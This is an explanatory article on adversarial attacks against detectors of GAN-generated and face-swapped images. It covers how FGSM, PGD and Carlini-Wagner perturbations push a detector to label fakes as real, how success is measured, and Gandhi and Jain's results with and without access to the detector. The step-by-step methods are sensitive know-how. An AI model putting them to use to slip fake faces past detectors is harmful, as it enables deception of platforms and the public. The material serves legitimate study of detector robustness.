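# Adversarial attacks on detectors of GAN-generated faces: success rates with and without access to the model

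## What is a GAN-face detector, and what counts as a successful attack on one?

A GAN-face detector is a program that scores how likely it is that a picture of a face came from a generative adversarial network, or GAN, rather than a camera. Most of these detectors are neural networks trained on real and generated images, and research papers often call them forensic classifiers. As with other image classifiers, an attacker can compute a small change to the pixels, often too small to see, that makes the detector err. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, and using one is an adversarial attack. Reported success rates depend heavily on whether the attacker has a copy of the detector, and also on what the researchers count as a success.

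### How a GAN makes a face

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method, which trains two networks against each other. The generator takes a list of random numbers, the latent vector, and turns it into an image. The discriminator takes an image and returns the probability that it came from the training photographs. Both networks train on one quantity:

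V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real image, z is a latent vector, D and G are the discriminator and the generator, and E is an average over many images. V is high when the discriminator is right, so training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the discriminator to police and the generator to counterfeiters. They proved that, for networks of unlimited capacity, the game has a single optimum, where generated images follow exactly the same distribution as real ones and the discriminator can do no better than answer ½ for every image.

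At that optimum, no detector could work either. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* that actual GANs stop short of it. Detectors rely on the differences that remain between generated and real images.

The two GANs that matter most here, ProGAN and StyleGAN, both come from the chip company NVIDIA. Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017) described ProGAN in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*. Its training starts with images of 4×4 pixels and adds layers that repeatedly double the width and height, up to 1024×1024. Each doubling copies every pixel into its new neighbours, and further layers add detail. StyleGAN, which Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) described in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, builds on ProGAN but uses the latent vector differently.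 A small eight-layer network converts this vector of 512 random numbers into 512 others, which set the strength of the features at every layer of the generator. The generator starts from a fixed 4×4 block learned in training. The settings at the coarse layers control pose and face shape, and those at the fine layers control mostly colour and texture. Fresh random noise at each layer determines where single hairs and skin pores go. Karras, Laine and Aila trained StyleGAN on FFHQ, a collection of portraits they assembled for the purpose from the photo site Flickr.

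### The traces that detectors use

When a generator doubles an image's width and height, it has to fill in three out of every four pixels. In *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020) showed that this step, called upsampling, leaves a regular pattern that people do not notice. They used the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which represents an image as a sum of waves ranging from broad to fine. In photographs, the waves get steadily weaker as they get finer. Averaged over 10,000 StyleGAN faces, the spectrum had fine waves that were too strong and a grid of peaks throughout.

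The pattern is strong enough that almost any classifier can use it. Frank and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on 20,000 images, half FFHQ portraits and half StyleGAN faces, and tested it on another 10,000. It classified 75.78% of the test images correctly from raw pixels and 100% from DCT frequencies.

To check whether upsampling caused the traces, they trained StyleGAN three times on pictures of bedrooms, each time with a different way of filling in the new pixels. The linear classifier's accuracy on the frequencies was 98.24% with plain copying, and 85.96% and 84.20% with two smoother methods, which fits the upsampling explanation. The smoother methods did not remove the traces entirely, since a small non-linear network still reached 100% on all three.

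Upsampling probably doesn't explain all of the traces, though. Wang and colleagues saw relatively few periodic patterns in the spectra of ProGAN images, but their detector identified those images without error even after blurring removed fine detail. They concluded that the traces may not be confined to high frequencies.

### Two detectors that became targets

Wang and colleagues built their detector, which later papers often cite as Wang 2020, from ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier already trained on a large set of labelled photographs. They trained it further on 720,000 images, half real and half from ProGAN, in 20 categories such as airplanes, cats and sofas. One category is "person", but it is not a set of face portraits. During training they blurred and JPEG-compressed some images at random. They then tested the detector on images from 11 generators, including ProGAN, the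 only one used in training.

One version of the detector had an average precision of 99.6 on StyleGAN and 99.1 on StyleGAN2, which came out after the detector was built. Average precision measures how well a detector ranks fakes above real images, where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance. But the images in those tests show things like bedrooms, cats and cars. The test on faces, reported in an appendix, used 1,000 real and 1,000 StyleGAN faces, taken as JPEG files from whichfaceisreal.com. Without any attack, the detector classified 83.6% of them correctly, or 74.9% if the images were first resized.

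In *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios*, Hulzebosch, Ibrahimi and Worring (2020) tested such detectors on unfamiliar generators, unfamiliar data and post-processed images, and judged them not yet robust enough for real-world use. The Wang detector still became a standard reference point. *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes* (2022) describes both it and a successor, which Gragnaniello and colleagues built on the same architecture and dataset, as influential.

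For their main detector, Frank and colleagues instead used a small network of four convolutional layers, with about 170,000 adjustable weights, that takes only an image's DCT frequencies as input. It classifies each image as a real photograph or the output of one of four GANs, including ProGAN. On 128×128 images of celebrity faces it was correct 99.07% of the time, compared with 97.80% for the same network using pixels. On a bedroom dataset in which about half the test images had been altered, accuracy fell to 61.42% with blur and 48.99% with random noise. Training on similarly altered images raised these figures to 93.61% and 89.56%.

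Robustness to blur, noise and compression is poor evidence of robustness to adversarial perturbations, because only the latter are designed to push the detector's score in a chosen direction.

### Three kinds of fake image

The literature on "deepfake detection" mixes images that differ in how they were made and in what traces they carry.

Strictly speaking, GAN-face detection concerns wholly synthetic faces, in which the generator produces every pixel and the person does not exist.

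Face swaps put one person's face onto another person's head, and re-enactments keep the person but change the expression or movement to match someone else's. Much of the picture is still camera footage. Wang and colleagues noted that the swaps in their test set had gone through resizing, blending and video compression, which may have hidden the usual frequency patterns. GANs can also make swaps, and the results are GAN-generated faces that are not wholly synthetic. Gandhi and Jain (2020), in *Adversarial Perturbations Fool Deepfake Detectors*, made their 5,000 fakes this way, using a GAN that needs only one picture of each of the two people.

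Diffusion models form the third group. They start from random noise and remove it in many small steps, usually guided by a text prompt. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) used only text-to-image diffusion models in *RAID*, a benchmark of attacked images, arguing that these produce better images than GANs and are more widely used. With its original weights, the Wang detector scored slightly below chance on these images before any attack, so they retrained it. The "Wang" results in *RAID* are therefore for the same architecture with different weights, tested on a different kind of fake.

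Some studies fall into more than one group. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, attacked 2,000 fakes, of which only a quarter were entirely synthetic faces. The rest were split evenly among face swaps, re-enactments and edited faces. Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, attacked the Wang and Frank detectors, mostly with images from the Wang test set. That set includes altered celebrity faces and some face swaps, but its StyleGAN images are of bedrooms, cats and cars. Their results are the best known in the field, but they are mainly about GAN images in general, of which faces are one part.

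### What the attacker wants, and what the attacker has

An attack usually aims to get a fake face labelled as real. Carlini and Farid opened their paper with a case from early 2020, when a 17-year-old invented a congressional candidate called Andrew Walz, gave him a StyleGAN2 face and got his Twitter account verified. The Wang detector scored the portrait as 87% likely to be fake. After Carlini and Farid added a perturbation invisible to the eye, the detector scored it as 99% likely to be real.

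The reverse attack makes a detector classify a real photograph as fake, which would help someone who wanted to discredit the photograph. Carlini and Farid also tested this attack, but Gandhi and Jain deliberately excluded it and perturbed only fakes.

Neither goal requires a perturbation. Carlini and Farid pointed out that a person who needs a profile picture does not need one particular face. If a website's detector catches 90% of fakes, someone who keeps uploading new ones will get one through after ten tries on average. A perturbation attack must get a particular image past the detector while hardly changing it, which is harder. Such attacks are therefore a severe test of the detector, but possibly not the first thing a real forger would try.

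A white-box attacker has the detector's architecture and weights, and can use them to compute the gradient, which is how much the detector's score would change if each pixel got slightly lighter or darker. "Black-box" describes any attacker with less access than that, so it covers a wide range. Gandhi and Jain listed cases where the attacker sees the detector's probabilities, sees only its verdicts, or has its training data. Their own black-box attacker has the training data, which is a lot of access for a black-box attack. The attacker in Carlini and Farid knows the general type of detector but not its details. The attacker in Mamede and colleagues gets no weights, gradients or answers from the target detector while computing the perturbation. In their stricter test, the attacker also cannot use any model that shares the target's basic network design or that has seen all of its fake training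 images.

An attacker without access to the detector's gradients can use a transfer attack or a query attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a different detector, called the surrogate, and hopes that it also works on the target. In a query attack, the attacker submits many images to the target and uses its outputs to work out what to change.

### How large a change is allowed

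An attack that repainted the whole picture would prove nothing, so researchers limit or minimise the change. They treat the image as a long list of numbers. At 224×224 pixels with three colour channels, the list has 150,528 entries, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Three measures of change are common:

- ℓ0 is how many entries changed, by whatever amount.
- ℓ2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the ordinary straight-line distance.
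- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single entry.

The ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms can give very different measures of the same change. Turning one black pixel white makes a visible dot, with an ℓ0 of 3, an ℓ2 of √3 (about 1.73) and an ℓ∞ of 1, the largest value possible. Shifting every entry in the image by one grey level out of 255 is practically invisible, but it raises ℓ0 to 150,528, while ℓ2 is nearly the same at 1.52 and ℓ∞ falls to 0.004.

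The limit on ℓ∞ is usually called the perturbation budget, written ε, and success rates measured at very different budgets are not directly comparable. Mamede and colleagues allowed 8 grey levels out of 255, and Gandhi and Jain used about 5 in the simpler of their two attacks. For their ℓ0 attack, Carlini and Farid let no entry move by more than one grey level and looked for the smallest share of pixels they had to change to fool the detector. Eddoubi and colleagues allowed up to 32 levels. They also measured the distortion with a structural similarity index, on which identical images score 1. The average was 0.85 at 8 levels and 0.47 at 32, and they declined to call their perturbations imperceptible.

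### Four measures of success

The simplest measure, used by Gandhi and Jain, is the share of attacked fakes that the detector still labels fake. It can overstate the attack's effect because it includes fakes that the detector would have missed anyway.

Mamede and colleagues define the attack success rate (ASR) as the share of fakes correctly labelled before the attack that the target labels real afterwards. This excludes fakes that the detector had already missed. Suppose a detector catches 60 fakes out of 100, and after an attack it catches 30 of those 60 and none of the rest. Its accuracy on the fakes is now 30%, so 70% get past, but the ASR is 30 out of 60, or 50%. The two measures agree when the detector is nearly perfect before the attack, but differ when it is mediocre, as many detectors are on images unlike their training data.

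Both of these need a threshold, the score above which the detector labels an image fake. The third measure, the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher fake-score than a randomly chosen real image. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means that every real image gets a higher fake-score than every fake. AUC is the main measure in Carlini and Farid, whose black-box attack lowered the Wang detector's AUC from 0.96 to 0.22.

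It is tempting to read 0.22 as a success rate of 78%, and that is wrong. Take five photographs with raw scores (logits) of −5, −4, −3, −2 and −1, where anything above 0 counts as fake. Ten attacked fakes score −0.5, −1.5 and −3.5, with the other seven all at −6. That makes 50 pairs of one fake and one photograph. The fake at −0.5 outranks all five photographs, the one at −1.5 outranks four, the one at −3.5 outranks two, and the rest outrank none. The fake comes out higher in 11 pairs of 50, so the AUC is 0.22. All ten fakes are below 0, however, and the attack has succeeded every time. If the detector's operator moves the threshold, the success rate changes and the AUC does not:

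| Threshold | Fakes labelled real | Photographs labelled fake | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 0.22 |
| −2.5 | 8 of 10 | 2 of 5 | 0.22 |
| −5.5 | 7 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 0.22 |
| −10 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 0.22 |

An AUC does limit the range of possible success rates once the false-alarm rate is known. If 5% of real images set off the detector, every fake it still catches scores higher than at least 95% of the real images. With an AUC of 0.22, the detector can catch at most 0.22 ÷ 0.95, or 23%, of the fakes. The attack's success rate is therefore between 77% and 100%, and the AUC alone cannot narrow that range further.

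Even without an attack, a detector can rank images well and still label many of them incorrectly. On face swaps, Wang and colleagues' detector had a respectable average precision of 89.0, but at its ordinary threshold it labelled only 53.5% of the images correctly. The best possible threshold would have raised that to 80.7%.

The fourth measure is the relative loss of AUC, which Eddoubi and colleagues also call attack success rate:

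ASR = 100 × (AUC before − AUC after) ÷ AUC before

In the example with ten fakes, suppose that the AUC was 1 before the attack. This formula then gives 78%, whereas the ASR of Mamede and colleagues at a threshold of 0 gives 100% for the same images. Both measures are called ASR, but only the second is a share of images.

An attack's effect on AUC also depends on whether the attacker alters real images as well as fakes. Eddoubi and colleagues perturbed both, pushing each towards the wrong label, while the AUC of 0.22 in Carlini and Farid comes from attacking fakes alone. Suppose three photographs score −3, −2 and −1, three fakes score 1, 2 and 3, and the attack can move a score by 2.4. Attacking the fakes lowers their scores to −1.4, −0.4 and 0.6, so two of the three fall below 0 and pass as real. If the photographs are left alone, the fake still ranks higher in 8 of the 9 pairs, for an AUC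 of 0.89. If the attack also raises the photographs' scores, to −0.6, 0.4 and 1.4, the fake ranks higher in only 3 pairs and the AUC is 0.33. The relative loss in AUC is 11% in the first case and 67% in the second, although the perturbation strength is the same and the same two fakes pass as real.

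## How do FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks change a detector's verdict?

FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack all use the detector's gradient, so an attacker needs the detector's weights to run them on it directly. FGSM (the fast gradient sign method) changes every pixel once. PGD (projected gradient descent) changes them many times in smaller steps, and the Carlini-Wagner attack runs a longer search for the smallest change to the image that changes the verdict.

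### The gradient with respect to the pixels

Training a detector and attacking it both use backpropagation. In training, a loss function measures how wrong the detector is about an image, and backpropagation calculates how a small increase in each of the network's weights would change the loss. The training program then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses backpropagation to calculate how a small increase in each pixel value would change the loss. The result is the gradient, written g below, which has one number for each pixel value.

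The usual loss is cross-entropy. Suppose that a detector has a single output, the logit s(x), which is positive for images it labels fake. The probability it assigns to "fake" is p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and the loss on a fake image is J = −log p. This is close to 0 when the detector is sure that the image is fake, and it grows as p falls. Differentiating gives

g = −(1 − p) × (gradient of s)

Since 1 − p is always positive, a small pixel change that raises the loss also lowers the logit. Some papers describe an attack on a fake as raising the loss and others as lowering the fake-score, but for a detector with one output, both descriptions refer to the same direction.

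### FGSM: one step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced FGSM in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They replaced the loss with a linear approximation, which assumes that each pixel's effect stays the same however far that pixel or any other moves:

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

Here η is the perturbation, and an ℓ∞ budget of ε means that each ηᵢ must lie between −ε and +ε. The attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible. Each ηᵢ appears in only one term, so the attacker can choose it without regard to the others. The best choice is +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative. This holds even for pixels with very little effect, because moving them adds something to the loss and uses up none of the other pixels' allowance. The attacked image is therefore

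x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

and the loss rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of g.

The best step depends on how the budget limits the change. Take an image with three entries and a gradient of (3, −1, 0.5). If no entry may change by more than ε, the sign step raises the loss by 4.5ε, while a step proportional to the gradient raises it by only 3.4ε. Under an ℓ2 budget that limits the length of the change to r, the proportional step gains 3.2r and the sign step 2.6r. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives the general proof.

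Gandhi and Jain applied the formula to their face-swap detectors almost unchanged. They clipped the attacked images to keep every value between 0 and 1. After testing ε from 0.01 to 0.10, they chose 0.02 to balance the attack's effect against visible distortion.

### Why many tiny changes add up

An invented example shows how a change of one grey level can overturn a confident verdict. The detector is linear and has 224×224×3 = 150,528 inputs. It multiplies each input by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, then adds up the results and a constant to get the logit. One fake has a logit of +4, so the detector gives it a 98% probability of being fake.

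The attacker now moves every input by 1/255, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. Each change lowers the logit by 0.01 ÷ 255, or about 0.00004, and the 150,528 changes together lower it by 5.9. The logit is now −1.9, which gives a 13% probability of "fake", so the detector labels the image real.

Random noise of the same size barely moves the logit. If each input is raised or lowered at random, about half the changes raise the logit and half lower it. They mostly cancel, typically leaving a net change of about √150,528 × 0.00004, or 0.015. Aligned changes of the same size have 388 times the effect. To move the logit by 4, random noise would typically need an amplitude of about 263 grey levels, which exceeds the scale's maximum of 255.

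If there are n weights with average size m, a sign step changes a linear score by ε·m·n. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that this change grows with the number of inputs, while no single input changes by more than ε. They also compared aligned and random changes on a network that classifies handwritten digits. The network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images after ordinary training, and still misclassified 86.2% after training with random noise of ±ε.

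The formula overstates the vulnerability of large images because it treats m as fixed. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues noted that weights typically shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the number of inputs grows, so the effect of a sign step grows as √n instead of n. In the toy example, weights of 1/√150,528 would be about 0.0026, and a step of one grey level would lower the logit by 1.5. The attacker would need a step of three grey levels to change the verdict, which is still very small.

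FGSM is exact for a linear detector, but neural networks are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough, since designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this. Many networks behave like a large number of linear pieces joined together, and in the paper's tests an image and its FGSM version lay on different pieces. The networks were also less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one.

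Other measurements support the linear account. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) tracked the logit of the wrong class along the straight line from an image to its attacked version. On 1,000 test images from each of two datasets, the logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. These findings are compatible, because a path with many slight bends can still be nearly straight overall. The linear approximation therefore explains well why small perturbations work, but it is less reliable for choosing each pixel's final value.

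### PGD: repeated steps within the budget

The weakness of a single-step attack such as FGSM appears at larger budgets. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran FGSM on an object classifier with 50,000 photographs. Even the smallest budgets halved the classifier's accuracy, but raising the budget to 32 grey levels lowered it hardly any further. Accuracy fell towards zero only at budgets so large that people could no longer recognise the pictures either.

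This is expected if the gradient changes as the image is altered. Suppose that darkening a certain pixel lowers the fake-score for the first three grey levels and raises it after that. With a budget of 8 levels, FGSM darkens the pixel by 8 and may undo the whole reduction. An attacker who moves one level at a time and recomputes the gradient after each step will end up darkening it by about 3.

Kurakin and colleagues turned this into what they called the basic iterative method, now usually known as PGD:

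xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ)))

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, ∇J(xₜ) is the gradient at that image, and α is the step size, which is smaller than ε. Π is projection, which brings the image back within the budget if a step takes it outside. Under an ℓ∞ budget, projection clips each pixel value to within ε of its original value. If a pixel value started at 120 and ε is 8 grey levels, it must stay between 112 and 128, so a step from 127 to 129 ends at 128. Values must also stay within the image's normal range. Kurakin and colleagues used steps of one grey level, and their rule for the number of steps gives 10 when ε is 8.

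Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made PGD the standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They started each run from a random point within the budget instead of from the original image. The loss has many separate peaks within the budget, so a run could in principle get stuck on a low one. To see how much this mattered, they started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended on different peaks of nearly the same height, so they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

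The number of steps PGD needs depends on the network. Mądry and colleagues attacked a network they had trained to resist such attacks, using small colour photographs and an ε of 8 grey levels. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. They also found that for networks with ordinary training, when ε is small, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM does nearly as well as PGD.

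Against a detector with one output, the attacker can subtract the sign of the logit's gradient at each step. The same update can target several detectors at once. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a version of PGD that lowers a weighted sum of the "fake" logits of 12 detectors. The attack also uses momentum, so each step takes account of earlier gradients as well as the current one.

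### The Carlini-Wagner attack: the smallest change that works

FGSM and PGD aim to increase the detector's loss as much as possible within a fixed perturbation budget. The Carlini-Wagner attack instead searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the verdict. Carlini and Wagner developed three versions, which measure the perturbation's size by the ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. Gandhi and Jain used the ℓ2 version on deepfake detectors.

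Optimisation programs cannot easily handle a condition such as "the detector must label this image real", because the label flips abruptly. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a quantity that changes smoothly and added that to the size of the perturbation. For a fake image x and a detector with two outputs, Z_fake and Z_real, the attacker minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max(Z_fake(x′) − Z_real(x′), −κ)

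where x′ = ½(tanh w + 1), and the program adjusts w.

The first term is the squared ℓ2 distance between the attacked image and the original. Minimising this term alone would leave the image unchanged. Because each change is squared, one large change increases the term more than many small ones with the same total, so minimising it tends to spread the perturbation over the image.

The second term contains the logit margin, the amount by which the "fake" output exceeds the "real" one. The detector labels the image fake when the margin is positive and real when it is negative. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for this term on the same task and found the logit margin the most effective. They rated cross-entropy, the most common choice until then, the worst.

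The slope of cross-entropy changes too much during the attack for any single value of c to keep the loss in balance with the distance. In the toy example, the factor 1 − p is 0.018 at a logit of +4 and 0.5 at a logit of 0, so the push towards "real" becomes 28 times stronger as the image approaches the threshold. In Carlini and Wagner's networks, the average gradient of one such loss was about 500,000 times larger at the attacked image than at the original. The logits, by contrast, change at a fairly steady rate.

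Using logits also avoids a numerical problem. Carlini and Wagner designed their attack to test defensive distillation, a training method that had seemed to stop earlier attacks. Distillation made the logits about 100 times larger, which pushed the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounded the gradient of the loss to zero. Attacks that relied on that gradient could not find the perturbations that would fool the network, although they still existed.

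The number κ (kappa) sets how far past the threshold the attacker aims. Once the margin reaches −κ, the second term stops falling and the optimisation only works to shrink the perturbation. With κ = 0, Carlini and Wagner's default, the image ends up just on the "real" side. With κ = 5, the aim is a margin of −5, at which the detector gives a probability of 0.7% for "fake". A larger κ requires a larger perturbation. In the toy example, if the two-output margin is treated as the logit, every input must move by 0.68 grey levels for κ = 0, 1.5 for κ = 5 and 4.1 for κ = 20.

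The extra margin helps when a perturbation must also fool a second network whose scores differ from the first. Carlini and Wagner found that attacks transferred between two digit classifiers steadily more often as κ rose, and almost always at about κ = 20. Gandhi and Jain set κ to 200 after trying values up to 500 and inspecting the images for visible distortion. A margin of −200 would correspond to a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, but as they describe the attack, it already counts as successful when the margin term falls below 0, so an attacked image may not have reached the full margin.

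The tanh function lets the program change w freely while keeping every pixel valid. It converts any number into one between −1 and 1, so ½(tanh w + 1) always lies between 0 and 1. A w of 0 gives mid-grey and a w of 2 gives 0.98, which is nearly white. Clipping the pixels after each step, as PGD does, can interfere with optimisers that carry information from one step to the next. In practice the difference was small. On handwritten digits, the average ℓ2 distance was 3.47 with tanh and 3.41 with clipping. Neither method limits how far a pixel may move within the valid range, and the attack has no ε.

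### Finding the constant c

The constant c determines how much the verdict counts relative to the size of the perturbation. The toy detector shows what happens at different values when κ is 0:

| c | Change to each input (grey levels) | ℓ2 distance | Logit | Probability of "fake" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 1.0 | 73% |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 1.03 | 0 | 50% |
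| 10 | 0.68 | 1.03 | 0 | 50% |

Below about 0.53, the distance term outweighs the second term and the detector still classifies the image as fake. Above that, the logit reaches 0, which counts as real, and pushing it further does not improve the second term.

The attacker finds the critical value by binary search. Starting with a range from 0 to 100, the attacker would try 50, which works, then 25, 12.5 and so on down to 0.78, which all work. The next value, 0.39, fails. The attacker then tries 0.59, halfway between the last success and the last failure, and keeps halving the gap until the result is close to 0.53.

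For the toy detector, any c above 0.53 gives the same answer. The choice matters more on real networks. When c is large, the first steps follow the direction in which the margin falls fastest, almost regardless of distance, and the program may never reach the smallest perturbation. Carlini and Wagner tried values from 0.01 to 100 on handwritten digits. The attack rarely worked when c was below 0.1 and always worked when it was above 1, though the perturbations were then larger than necessary. The smallest c that worked gave a perturbation within 5% of the best one they found in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

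### The simpler form for a detector with one output

Many detectors have only one output. Gandhi and Jain gave theirs two so that the Carlini-Wagner formula would fit, but the formula is just as easy to adapt. Carlini and Farid minimised

‖δ‖₂ + c · s(x + δ)

where δ is the perturbation and s is the detector's fake-score. A single score already combines the evidence for "fake" and "real", so there is no margin between two outputs to compute. The attack succeeds when s falls below the detector's threshold, which they set so that 5% of real images would trigger a false alarm. They too searched for c between 0 and 100. The formula has no −κ to stop the score from falling further, so if c is too large the program keeps pushing after the verdict has changed and makes the perturbation bigger than it needs to be.

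Perturbations can also be too small to survive saving the image. Image files usually store whole grey levels, so rounding removes any change of less than half a level. For a 224×224 image, this erases any evenly spread perturbation with an ℓ2 size below 0.76. Carlini and Farid found perturbations so small that saving the images as PNG files undid the attack.

Their ℓ0 attack, which caps every change at one grey level, avoids this. It runs the ℓ2 attack under the cap, fixes the pixels that changed least at their original values, and repeats with the rest. On the toy detector, where all the weights are the same size, the attacker would have to change 102,000 of the 150,528 inputs, or 68%, to bring the logit down to 0.

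Carlini and Farid also used a version with a fixed budget, in which the attacker minimises s(x + δ) while keeping the size of δ below ε. This version has no constant c to search for, and with an ℓ∞ budget it is the problem PGD solves.

### What the attacks cost

FGSM needs one gradient per image, and PGD needs one per step. Single PGD runs by Mądry and colleagues took 7 to 100 steps. Their most thorough test ran 100 steps from each of 20 starting points, which required 2,000 gradients per image.

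The Carlini-Wagner attack needs a full optimisation for each value of c. Carlini and Farid used 1,000 iterations per value. Gandhi and Jain used up to 1,000 for each of five values, or up to 5,000 in all. In their original experiments, Carlini and Wagner used 20 values with 10,000 iterations each, or 200,000 gradients for one image. Most of those iterations were a precaution, as 1,000 per value were enough to get within 5% of the final result 92% of the time.

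Running times depend as much on software and hardware as on the method. Gandhi and Jain needed about two minutes per image for the Carlini-Wagner attack, while Carlini and Farid reported less than a tenth of a second per image for their own attack. Carlini and Wagner found that running hundreds of attacks in parallel on a graphics processor made their ℓ2 attack 10 to 100 times faster. Even two minutes per image wouldn't stop someone from disguising a single profile picture.

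The extra computation mainly makes perturbations smaller. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of gradient attacks on object classifiers, allowing each at most 2,000 passes through the network per image. For attacks that need a preset perturbation limit, ε, they searched for the smallest value that worked. On small colour photographs, FGSM used only about 20 gradients, even with this search, and eventually fooled the network on 97.6% of images. But it scored only 62.9 on a scale where 100 means matching the smallest perturbation any attack found. The best ℓ∞ attack, a refinement of PGD, scored 97.6. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size, and nearly all used only the gradient's direction or signs.

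A successful attack proves that a detector is vulnerable at that perturbation size, but a failed attack may only have been too weak. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) therefore recommended combining several attacks and reporting accuracy over a range of perturbation sizes. When they changed the perturbation size used to rank ten object classifiers, all ten moved by at least two places. Studies of fake-image detectors often still rely on PGD at a single perturbation size of 8 grey levels. In *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026), this attack defeated all five of the existing detectors tested.

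## What happened when the same attacks were run with and without access to the detector?

Gandhi and Jain ran FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack on GAN-generated faces, with and without access to the detector. With access, three of the four runs got every fake past the detector, and the fourth got about 92% of the detected fakes past it. Without access, the success rates ranged from about 73% to 95%. The attacker without access still had the detector's training data, so someone who knew less would probably do worse.

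### The faces and the two detectors

The dataset contains 10,000 images. Half are photographs picked at random from CelebA, a large collection of celebrity pictures, and half are fakes that Gandhi and Jain made. Face-swap programs usually need many pictures of everyone involved, because they train a shared encoder, which reduces any face to a compact code, and a separate decoder for each person, which turns the code back into that person's face. Gandhi and Jain avoided this by using the few-shot face translation GAN, which learns from many people how to turn one face into another and can then do the same for people it has never seen.

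The program's developer, shaoanlu, describes it as a GAN for face-swapping (*fewshot-face-translation-GAN*), so a detector of fully synthetic StyleGAN portraits might respond differently to the same attacks.

Both detectors are standard image classifiers. VGG-16 is a plain stack of layers, while ResNet-18 has shortcuts that carry information around some of its layers and is a smaller version of the Wang detector's network. Gandhi and Jain trained both on the same 75% of the images, in five passes, and kept 1,250 photographs and 1,250 fakes for testing. VGG classified 99.7% of the test images correctly and ResNet 93.2%. ResNet missed 4.6% of the fakes and labelled 8.9% of the photographs fake.

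They ran FGSM with an ε of 0.02 (about 5 grey levels) and the Carlini-Wagner attack with a κ of 200. They first searched for c between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10¹⁰, then narrowed the range to 100 to 10,000, which contained the values selected most often.

In the white-box tests, each perturbation was computed on the detector under attack. In the black-box tests, each detector served as the surrogate for the other. A fake perturbed using ResNet gave a white-box result when it was tested on ResNet and a black-box result when it was tested on VGG. The perturbation was the same in both tests, so any difference in the results comes from the change of detector.

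### How many fakes the detectors still caught

The table gives the share of fakes that each detector still labelled fake:

| Detector | No attack | FGSM, black-box | FGSM, white-box | Carlini-Wagner, black-box | Carlini-Wagner, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 99.7% | 8.9% | 0.0% | 26.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 95.4% | 20.8% | 7.5% | 4.6% | 0.0% |

With 1,250 fakes, the choice of test images could shift the figures for attacked fakes by about 2.5 percentage points at most, which is too little to explain the larger differences. It is harder to know how much retraining the two detectors would change the figures, because each row describes a single trained network.

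The ASR of Mamede and colleagues counts only fakes that were detected before the attack. Converting the table to this measure requires assuming that the attack never makes a detector catch a fake it had missed before. The success rate is then 1 minus the ratio of the accuracy after the attack to the accuracy before it. For black-box FGSM on ResNet, this gives 1 − 20.8 ÷ 95.4, or 78%.

The assumption is plausible because the perturbations are designed to push the detector towards "real", but a perturbation computed on a different detector could sometimes have the opposite effect. Some of the fakes caught after the attack would then be ones the detector had originally missed, so the true success rate would be higher than the converted one. For black-box FGSM on ResNet, the rate could be as high as 83%. VGG originally missed so few fakes that its rates could rise by only 0.3 points.

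Arranging the converted rates by the detector used to compute the perturbation shows how much each set of images lost in the transfer:

| Attack | Detector used to compute it | Success on that detector (white-box) | Success on the other detector (black-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | VGG-16 | 100% | 78% |
| FGSM | ResNet-18 | 92% | 91% |
| Carlini-Wagner | VGG-16 | 100% | 95% |
| Carlini-Wagner | ResNet-18 | 100% | 73% |

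Without access to the detector, the attacks' success rates fell by about 14 percentage points on average, with individual drops ranging from 1 to 27 points. FGSM perturbations computed on ResNet worked almost as well on VGG as on ResNet. The Carlini-Wagner attack had both the best and the worst black-box results, depending on which detector was the surrogate.

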